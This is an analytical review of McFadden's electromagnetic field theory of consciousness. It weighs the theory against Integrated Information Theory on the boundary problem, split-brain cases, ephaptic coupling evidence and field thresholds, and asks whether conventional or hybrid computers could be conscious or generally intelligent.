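In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden judged theories of consciousness by whether they sort things roughly as most people would, counting people, dogs and cats as conscious but not plants, toasters or power grids. He argued that IIT fails this test. The immune system has about 10¹² cells, ten times his figure for the brain's neurons, and they communicate through hundreds of kinds of molecule. Researchers have also measured its mutual information, which is how much the state of one part reveals about another. McFadden concluded that the immune system probably contains subsystems with high Φ, and he argued that IIT also misclassifies power grids and even photodiodes.

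In the review record of McFadden's paper, one reviewer objected that high mutual information need not mean high Φ. If two clocks are set to the same time, for example, you can tell what one displays by looking at the other, but neither affects the other, so a cut between them changes nothing. McFadden replied that nobody can prove or disprove that the two measures are similar, because Φ is impossible to calculate, and that they would probably rank systems alike at the extremes. But if nobody can calculate Φ for the immune system, he has no basis for saying that it is high. When the reviewer suggested that it was probably much lower than the brain's, McFadden answered that he didn't see why and called it "a moot point".

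The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already given a stronger example. He pointed out that a grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough, even when every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues answer that such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, but they concede that many people will still find this counterintuitive.

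The reviewers also corrected McFadden on exclusion. In his first draft, he argued that IIT fails to define the limits of a system. One reviewer explained that a city would not be conscious, because far less information passes between its inhabitants than within each of their brains. Another pointed out that a brain may contain several separate conscious systems, perhaps including a weak one in the cerebellum. McFadden replied that all parts of the brain share information and therefore overlap. But in IIT, systems overlap if they have parts in common, and two systems can exchange signals without sharing any neurons. McFadden repeats the mistake in the published paper, where he treats the cerebellum's connections to the cortex as a reason it could not be a separate system.

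Both reviewers who discussed IIT in detail thought that very small values of Φ were not a problem for the theory. Tononi calls such minimal systems "ontological dust", and a brain in dreamless sleep might have a Φ many orders of magnitude below its waking value. McFadden answered that no supporter of IIT had proposed a minimum Φ for consciousness, so a large drop does not amount to unconsciousness. He is right about what IIT implies, and Barrett and colleagues accept that all matter belongs to some conscious system at every moment, though usually one with almost no experience. Whether that refutes IIT depends on how much weight common sense deserves. One reviewer thought that researchers should first test a theory against the different states of the adult human brain, where the evidence is firmer.

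McFadden's best argument against exclusion is that something besides Φ must explain why only the system with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi says nature doesn't need to calculate Φ, just as planets don't need to calculate their orbits. McFadden replies that the largest planet doesn't gain a new property that all the smaller ones lack. Barrett and colleagues themselves describe exclusion as the only axiom that isn't obvious from introspection.

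### Why a toaster isn't conscious

McFadden faces a similar question, because a toaster has an electromagnetic field too. In 2020 he answered that people and toasters are both made of matter but only people are alive, so it is not odd that only some fields are conscious. He added that a conscious field must, at minimum, be complex enough to encode complex computations and have "causal power capable of transferring thoughts to another conscious being".

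The second condition is circular as a definition. Testing whether a field is conscious requires already knowing what a thought is and whether the recipient is conscious. The recipient would have to pass the same test, and so on. In the analogy with life, a biologist can describe metabolism and reproduction without using the word "alive", but the second condition doesn't describe consciousness in independent terms. The condition makes more sense as a way of recognising consciousness in others, who can report what they think, but then it doesn't explain what makes a field conscious.

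In 2023 McFadden gave a better definition, after a reviewer asked for one. He defined a conscious system as one that generates physically integrated information complex enough to encode thoughts, where this information acts on the system to produce actions that report those thoughts. He no longer mentions another conscious being, but he still relies on "thoughts". He also gives no threshold for how complex the information must be, although he had criticised IIT for having no minimum Φ.

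Keppler (2021), in *Building Blocks for the Development of a Self-Consistent Electromagnetic Field Theory*, had already criticised McFadden on this point, asking why any restriction on a field's shape, function or ability to communicate should separate conscious fields from unconscious ones. A more precise figure for complexity would not answer him, because it would not explain why experience should begin at that figure. Keppler proposes instead that consciousness is a basic feature of the zero-point field, the electromagnetic field that remains even in empty space, and that brains draw experiences from it by resonance. But he too needs a dividing line, which he draws between systems that can resonate with this field and those that cannot. His question about McFadden's conditions is a good one whether or not his alternative is right.

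The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than half of the brain's total, yet most researchers think it contributes little or nothing to experience. IIT's supporters attribute this to its structure, but McFadden notes that they relied on a model with only 12 elements. He argues instead that the cerebellum's information does not reach the brain's global field, because EEG and MEG barely detect the cerebellum, perhaps because the fields from its tightly folded surface cancel out. Yet he accepts that local field potentials in the cerebellum have typical values, and he cites an experiment in which Han and colleagues found that ephaptic coupling, the direct influence of electric fields on neurons, promotes synchronous firing there. If acting on neurons makes a field conscious, part of the cerebellum's field seems to be conscious too. McFadden can exclude it by requiring the information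 to spread widely, but he would then need to specify how widely.

### Where one mind ends

The boundary problem is the question of what sets the limits of a single conscious subject. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* that anyone who explains how an experience holds together must also explain why the process stops. They ask why experience seems to have a sharp edge, why it belongs to a person instead of a cell or a crowd, why minds are private, and how the boundary persists from one moment to the next.

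Field theories make this problem harder, because a field has no edge. McFadden writes that the brain only ever has one EM field, and uses this to explain why people have one stream of conscious thought. In the same paper, he writes that the universe has a single EM field. If belonging to one field were enough to unite information in one mind, everyone would share a mind. Fields weaken rapidly with distance, which explains why people don't normally read each other's thoughts, but weakening is gradual and doesn't create a boundary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that McFadden has compared the conductive fluid around the brain to a Faraday cage, a shell that blocks outside fields. They infer that his theory would predict one merged mind if someone could safely remove this barrier between two adjacent brains.

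Gómez-Emilsson and Percy base their own proposal on topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Field lines can form closed loops, and physicists have made knotted beams of light. The proposal is that the brain's activity creates closed pockets of field, each with a sharp boundary and its own point of view. Observers moving at different speeds would agree on where these boundaries were, though they might disagree about which events were simultaneous. A brain could contain billions of pockets, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that only one at a time includes the activity of immediate memory, and that the sequence of such pockets forms a person's continuing experience.

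Such pockets would give field theorists the sharp boundary they need, but nobody has found any in a brain. Magnetic field lines almost always form closed loops, so a loop alone cannot mark the boundary of a mind. Knotted light is also a doubtful guide, because its wavelength is tiny compared with the knot, while the brain's slow rhythms correspond to wavelengths of thousands of kilometres. The idea is presented as a concept, with simulations and experiments outlined to test it.

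McFadden has no rule for deciding where one conscious part of the brain's electromagnetic field ends, although the field itself can be measured. Integrated Information Theory does have a rule, its exclusion postulate, which gives every mind an exact boundary, but nobody can calculate where that boundary lies.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Early studies suggested that each hemisphere then had its own consciousness. This looked like a problem for field theories, since both hemispheres still share a skull and, presumably, a field.

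In 2020 McFadden answered that the operation cuts the relays of synchronised neurons that the field depends on over long distances. He wrote that without them the information in the field stays "locked in each hemisphere", in which case the theory would predict two minds.

By 2023 McFadden had changed his prediction. He cited newer studies and reanalyses suggesting that split-brain patients have a divided visual field but a unified consciousness. Patients can respond with either hand to something on either side of their visual field. McFadden wrote that his theory predicts this unity, because the brain's electromagnetic field remains "singular and unified" with or without the corpus callosum. He presented the result as a problem for IIT, because Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had predicted that a mind would split once the Φ of the whole brain fell below that of each hemisphere.

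McFadden admitted that indirect connections between the hemispheres survive split-brain surgery, so it isn't clear what IIT predicts for these patients. Those connections might relay signals between synchronised neurons, which would let him explain unity without abandoning his 2020 account. But he attributed unity to the brain having a single field, which was already part of that account. His explanation also doesn't show why the field would unite the hemispheres but not what they see.

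The two accounts have different consequences for the boundary problem. If information joins a single consciousness only where neurons relay it, the wiring largely determines where a mind ends, and the fact that the field is single explains little. If the field keeps a mind whole after the wiring is cut, McFadden must find another explanation for why two people whose heads are close together have separate minds.

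A cleaner test would be a brain with two active hemispheres and no nerve connections at all between them. IIT and McFadden's 2020 explanation both predict two minds in such a brain, but his 2023 explanation predicts one. Until he chooses between his two explanations, neither result would count against his theory. He holds more firmly that a field with no effect on any neuron cannot be conscious in his sense, however unified or complex it is.

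## Whether the field acts on neurons, and what follows for computers

McFadden's theory is right only if the brain's electromagnetic field changes what neurons do. In presenting his evidence, he mixes three claims: that neurons fire in synchrony when a person or animal is aware of something, that electric fields in the brain influence firing, and that the field itself is conscious. Neurons could fire in synchrony during awareness even if the field did nothing. If the field does influence firing, consciousness could still belong entirely to neurons.

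### Synchrony and awareness

The synchrony experiment that McFadden described most fully in 2020 came from David Leopold's laboratory. Wilke, Logothetis and Leopold (2006) reported it in *Local field potential reflects perceptual suppression in monkey visual cortex*. They used an illusion in which a conspicuous target seems to vanish while it is still on the screen. *Search for Information-Bearing Components in Neural Data* describes a version of the task. A monkey fixes its gaze and a red disk appears. After 1.4 seconds, moving dots appear around the disk, and on some trials it seems to disappear, which the monkey has learned to report by releasing a lever. The screen is the same whether or not the disk seems to disappear, so the picture can't explain a difference in brain activity.

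The researchers recorded the firing of neurons and the local field potentials in three visual areas, V1, V2 and V4. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, and V4 lies at a later stage. Firing in V1 and V2 was unrelated to whether the monkey saw the target, but firing in V4 was related. The field's power at low frequencies, particularly 9 to 30 hertz, changed with visibility in all three areas.

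McFadden reports the results for V1 and V2 accurately but leaves out the firing in V4. He concludes that firing rates in the primary visual cortex do not "see" the target but that synchrony does. The V4 results give less reason to look beyond neurons, because the neurons that matter for perception may be further along the visual pathway. He also assumes that synchronous firing produced the changes in the field, although the researchers measured the field's power.

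A later experiment with a similar illusion makes the field signal harder to interpret. *Neural activity in the visual thalamus reflects perceptual suppression* (2009) describes recordings from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, in two macaques. In the pulvinar, one part of the thalamus, firing changed with the target's visibility even when the monkeys made no report. Field power at 9–30 hertz also dropped when the target vanished, but only when the monkeys were reporting what they saw. In the thalamus, at least, firing was the better guide to perception, and the change in the field may have had more to do with the task.

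Two other studies also count against a simple link between the field and awareness. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from V1 while a flash to one eye suppressed the image in the other, and found a small change in activity in both anaesthetised and awake monkeys. Poland, Bhonsle and colleagues (2021) measured people's EEG in *Reduced alpha amplitudes predict perceptual suppression*. Rhythms of 8 to 12 hertz were stronger beforehand on trials where the target stayed visible, unlike the pattern found with faint or masked targets.

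McFadden argues that synchrony needs a field to explain it, because neurons deliver the same information whether or not they fire at the same time. But timing also matters at synapses. Suppose a neuron needs another 10 millivolts to fire, and each of twenty inputs adds 1 millivolt that fades within a few hundredths of a second. The neuron fires if the inputs arrive together, but not if they are spread over a second. Synchronised neurons therefore have more effect on their targets, which could explain why their information spreads through the brain and reaches awareness.

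In *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, McFadden (2023) also argued that many arrangements of neural activity could produce the same EEG trace. If consciousness depended on the neurons, he thinks, unconscious activity that happened to produce the same trace would weaken the correlation between EEG and consciousness. But those arrangements would produce different fields inside the brain too, so the argument, if it worked, would also weaken the correlation between EEG and a conscious field.

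McFadden also cites work by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller on working memory, in which the neurons that held a memory varied from trial to trial while the electric field remained more stable. This is evidence about where to look for a memory, but the field could be more stable even if the brain doesn't use it. A field adds up the activity of many neurons, and a total usually varies less than its parts.

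### Electric fields and firing

The evidence that fields influence neurons is much stronger than it was when McFadden first proposed the theory. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and pins into monkeys' visual cortex to disrupt its currents, and found no effect on vision. Hunt and MacIver, who both support field theories, write in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) that this result discouraged research on the subject for decades. They argue that metal at the surface could not have blocked fields that permeate the tissue.

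McFadden's 2020 paper relies partly on two studies from around 2010. In the first, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick applied electric fields to slices of cortex. According to Hunt and MacIver, fields as weak as 0.5 volts per metre (0.5 millivolts per millimetre) changed the network's activity. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues then showed that local fields could coordinate the firing of individual neurons. Summarising the work of this period, Hunt and MacIver give a gradient of about 6 millivolts per millimetre, comparable to natural conditions, and report the strongest effect for fields below 8 hertz, which is slower than the rhythm in the monkey experiment.

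In 2019 another group cut slices of hippocampus in two and found that slow waves of activity could cross a gap of up to 0.4 millimetres. No synapse could have carried the signal across. This is good evidence that a field generated by neurons can activate other neurons, though only over a short distance.

Several results since 2024 have extended these findings:

- Lee and colleagues (2024) found that applied fields entrained neurons in both rodent and human cortex. Excitatory pyramidal neurons followed slow and fast fields, while the inhibitory types they tested mainly followed fast ones.
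- A 2025 study of fruit flies found that an ion channel tunes how strongly taste neurons respond to one another's fields. Human cells have a related channel, and it worked when the researchers substituted it for the fly's. According to Poom, these interactions let a sweet taste suppress a bitter one.
- In a 2024 computer model, ephaptic coupling increased the complexity of a network's activity by 7 to 13 per cent.

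The fly study is probably the most useful for McFadden, because the fly produces the fields itself and benefits from them. Together these experiments make it hard to dismiss the brain's field as a by-product. But none of them measured awareness, and a slice of hippocampus can pass a signal through its field even though no one supposes the slice is conscious.

McFadden also cites transcranial magnetic stimulation, which he described in 2020 as producing fields of "similar magnitude" to the brain's own. A typical pulse induces about 100 volts per metre in the cortex, far more than the few volts per metre in these experiments, so it can make neurons fire directly. He points out that pulses over V1 can cause blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they can't see, and suggests that fields disrupt conscious processing more easily than unconscious processing. Disrupting the neurons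 in V1 would explain the result equally well. Weak electrical stimulation is more relevant, and Hunt and MacIver report effects on behaviour at 0.4 to 0.8 volts per metre, but the field could cause these effects by changing when neurons fire, without being conscious.

### A threshold for consciousness

In 2020 McFadden claimed that his theory has an advantage over IIT because it has a measurable threshold, the field strength that can modulate neurons' firing. He has since given inconsistent figures for this threshold. In *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* he wrote that a gradient of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre appears to be necessary, but he cited Fröhlich and McCormick, whose experiments found effects at 0.5 millivolts per millimetre, according to Hunt and MacIver.

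In December 2023, in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden called the threshold "currently unknown" and wrote that it probably depends on a neuron's resting voltage, anatomy and surroundings. He proposed only that the field should at least exceed the thermal noise across a neuron's membrane. He told a reviewer that his figure for this noise, 13 microvolts, comes from a noise field of 2,600 volts per metre across a membrane 5 nanometres thick. He considered local field potentials, at 1 to 1,000 microvolts, strong enough.

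These two voltages are not directly comparable. An electrode measures a local field potential against a reference point, but the field's effect on a neuron depends on how much the voltage outside the neuron varies along its length. In a gradient of 2 millivolts per millimetre, a neuron half a millimetre long has a difference of 1 millivolt between its ends. Only part of that difference appears across the membrane, but the full 1 millivolt is nearly eighty times McFadden's minimum.

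The theory's predictions depend on the threshold used. When McFadden used thermal noise as the threshold, he calculated that one neuron's field could affect about 200 neighbours. With a threshold of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, he wrote that thousands or millions of aligned neurons had to fire together, and concluded that small networks are unconscious.

There may be no single threshold. The reviewer pointed out that a field's influence on a neuron is a matter of degree. A field that raises a neuron's voltage by 0.2 millivolts will make it fire if it is 0.1 millivolts short of its firing threshold, but will do almost nothing if it is 10 millivolts short. Researchers could measure these effects precisely and still not know which of them involve experience. McFadden's threshold is for influencing neurons, and it marks the start of consciousness only if his theory is true.

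### Separating the field from the neurons

In a review published in November 2026 in the same journal as McFadden's paper, Poom argues for field theories based on the unity of experience and on timing. Patterns of activity across the sensory cortex can form within a few milliseconds, then last for 80 to 120 milliseconds. He thinks that signals passing from synapse to synapse are too slow to coordinate such changes, and that a field could do it almost instantly.

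He also points to the P300, an EEG wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Loops of activity between visual areas begin after 100 to 150 milliseconds, yet for up to 450 milliseconds people may be unable to report something they are attending to. Poom concludes that the P300 matches the onset of awareness better than the loops do. This counts against theories that place consciousness in the early loops, but it doesn't favour a field over neurons. Dehaene, who explains consciousness by networks of neurons, also treats the P300 as a signature of consciousness.

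The main difficulty, which Poom acknowledges, is that neural activity and the field depend on each other so closely that their causal roles are hard to separate, and that most field theories don't specify which field patterns are conscious. He suggests testing field theories by disrupting the field in the part of the cortex that represents, say, a hand, while leaving ordinary neural processing largely intact. If the theories are right, the person should lose some conscious feeling in the hand.

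The problem is that people report their feelings by speaking or moving, which requires neurons, so if the report changes, some neurons must have fired differently. McFadden's theory also implies that the relevant field affects firing, so nobody could remove it and leave all the firing unchanged. A convincing experiment would also have to reproduce the altered firing without the altered field, and show that the feeling in the hand was then normal.

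McFadden's untested predictions face similar problems. In 2020 he predicted that suitably shaped radio or microwave fields could strengthen or inhibit the movement a person makes in response to a stimulus. He expected the effect to depend on the field's frequency and phase relative to brain waves such as the P300. But a microwave at one gigahertz completes 300 million cycles in the time the P300 takes to appear. Neurons respond far too slowly to follow it, so a field that oscillates at the frequency of brain waves would make a better test.

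In 2023 McFadden proposed cancelling the brain's field in live animals by applying a field of equal strength and opposite phase. A change in behaviour would support his claim that the field influences action and count against the view that it is a by-product, but it would not show that the field is conscious.

His other, more ambitious proposal uses drawings that look like either a vase or two faces. He predicts that experimenters could switch which one a viewer sees by changing when neurons fire while keeping their firing rates the same. The information would stay in the firing rates but appear in the field only when the neurons fired in step. However, as the example of the twenty inputs shows, changing the timing also changes which neurons fire next, so a theory based on synapses could predict the same switch.

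McFadden also compares his feedback loop to devices that let paralysed people control machines through their EEG. Users experience the results as their own actions, and he thinks everyone's brain contains a similar loop. The devices show that the field carries information about what a person intends. But they detect that information with equipment engineers built, so their success is not evidence that neurons also respond to it.

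### Computers that work "solely through matter"

McFadden predicts that no computer that computes "solely through matter" will ever be conscious, whatever its complexity, design or speed. He means computers whose engineers prevent the fields of different components from interfering with one another, so that each transistor's field acts only on its own switch and no field combines information from the whole machine. The quoted phrase does not literally describe any modern computer, because a transistor on a chip uses an electric field to control a current.

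In 2020 McFadden estimated that the brain performs a billion billion calculations per second. He expected computers to exceed that speed within about a decade, which would test his prediction. In 2025 he described computers' power and speed as competitive with the brain's. But speed can't settle the matter without a way to recognise a conscious computer. McFadden accepts that a "demonstrably conscious" conventional computer would falsify his theory, but he gives no clear criterion for one. He told the reviewers of his 2023 paper that he would believe his laptop was conscious "when it begs me not to turn it off", and admitted that such criteria were woolly. A language model can already produce that plea on request, and few people would accept it as proof of consciousness.

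McFadden thinks researchers at the University of Sussex may have accidentally built a computer that uses its electromagnetic field. They worked with a chip whose circuits software can rearrange. Starting from random arrangements, they kept those that were better at telling two musical tones apart, and after 5,000 generations they had a chip that did it well. Some components were essential although no wire connected them to the inputs or outputs.

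McFadden has explained the chip's behavior in two ways. In 2020 he wrote that the researchers usually worked at night with a radio on, and that the chip had come to depend on the radio's field. In the later *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, he left out the radio and wrote that the chip had probably used fields between its own components. The second explanation is more relevant to his theory, since in the first the field comes from outside the chip. The unconnected components don't prove either explanation, because parts of a chip can also affect one another through a shared power supply or through heat. The experiment does show that selection can exploit physical effects that a designer would try to remove, which is how McFadden thinks brains came to use their fields.

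### General intelligence

In the 2020 paper McFadden also claimed that conventional computers had shown no sign of the general intelligence that conscious minds have. By 2025 he was arguing that only a conscious AI would achieve it. His examples of general intelligence were freeing a rope from a bicycle wheel, seeing what is wrong with an impossible triangle, and understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen. Yet in January 2023 he had written that intelligence is "substrate independent" and that electronic circuits and insect colonies can have it. The two views are consistent only if general intelligence is very different from the intelligence he described in 2023.

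By late 2026, AI models running on conventional chips could interpret unfamiliar poems, explain how to free the rope, carry out long programming tasks and prove major new mathematical theorems. Their abilities are uneven, and explaining a repair is easier for them than doing it with a robot's hands. But McFadden claimed that machines without a binding field cannot bring ideas together to understand a poem or plan a solution, and these machines do both. He could reply that they don't really understand, but then he would be using "understanding" to mean something conscious, and his claim would no longer be about what computers can do.

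This provides little direct evidence about whether computers have experiences, since a machine might solve every problem a person can and feel nothing. But it removes some of McFadden's evidence, because he had presented computers' lack of general intelligence as something his theory explained. It also weakens his account of evolution. If general intelligence doesn't require a conscious field, he needs another reason why natural selection would have favoured one.

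Energy might be that reason. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan uses around 28 million. In 2025 McFadden suggested that electromagnetic fields account for part of the difference, because they could coordinate many neurons without long connections or extra firing. He called this plausible but had no measurement of how much energy the field saves.

### A computer with a field

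McFadden's 2025 paper outlines a hybrid computer with three layers. The first contains ordinary logic circuits, which also generate electromagnetic fields. In the second, these fields combine and interfere. The third contains components sensitive to the combined field, such as specially designed transistors, which feed its effects back into the logic circuits. This copies the loop he proposes for the brain, and he predicts that the machine could be conscious.

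He calls the design "very sketchy" and lists serious obstacles. Outside signals could disrupt the field, and nobody has an established method for training such a machine. He suggests that the machine could be especially useful for tasks that need a quick grasp of a situation, such as autonomous decision-making or understanding language, but offers no calculation or experiment to support this. In 2020 he had pointed out that a conventional computer can use the field equations to calculate how a magnet will arrange iron filings. In principle, it could also calculate the behaviour of the hybrid's field to any useful precision. The hybrid might be faster or use less energy, but ordinary computers could match any kind of intelligence it had.

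In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines. They sort the objections by whether they concern what a machine can do, the algorithm it uses, or its physical construction. They also grade how strong each objection's conclusion is, from doubt that computation is enough for consciousness to the claim that digital consciousness is impossible. They place the electromagnetic objection, including McFadden's prediction, under physical construction and in the strongest grade, but take no position on whether it is right.

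That classification fits his claim about experience, provided that "digital" means a conventional computer, since he thinks a machine that combined digital circuits with a suitable field could be conscious. His claim about general intelligence belongs in a different category, because it concerns what a machine can do. The progress of AI is strong evidence against that claim, but it has almost no bearing on the claim about experience, because no performance on a task would show whether a machine needs a field to feel anything.
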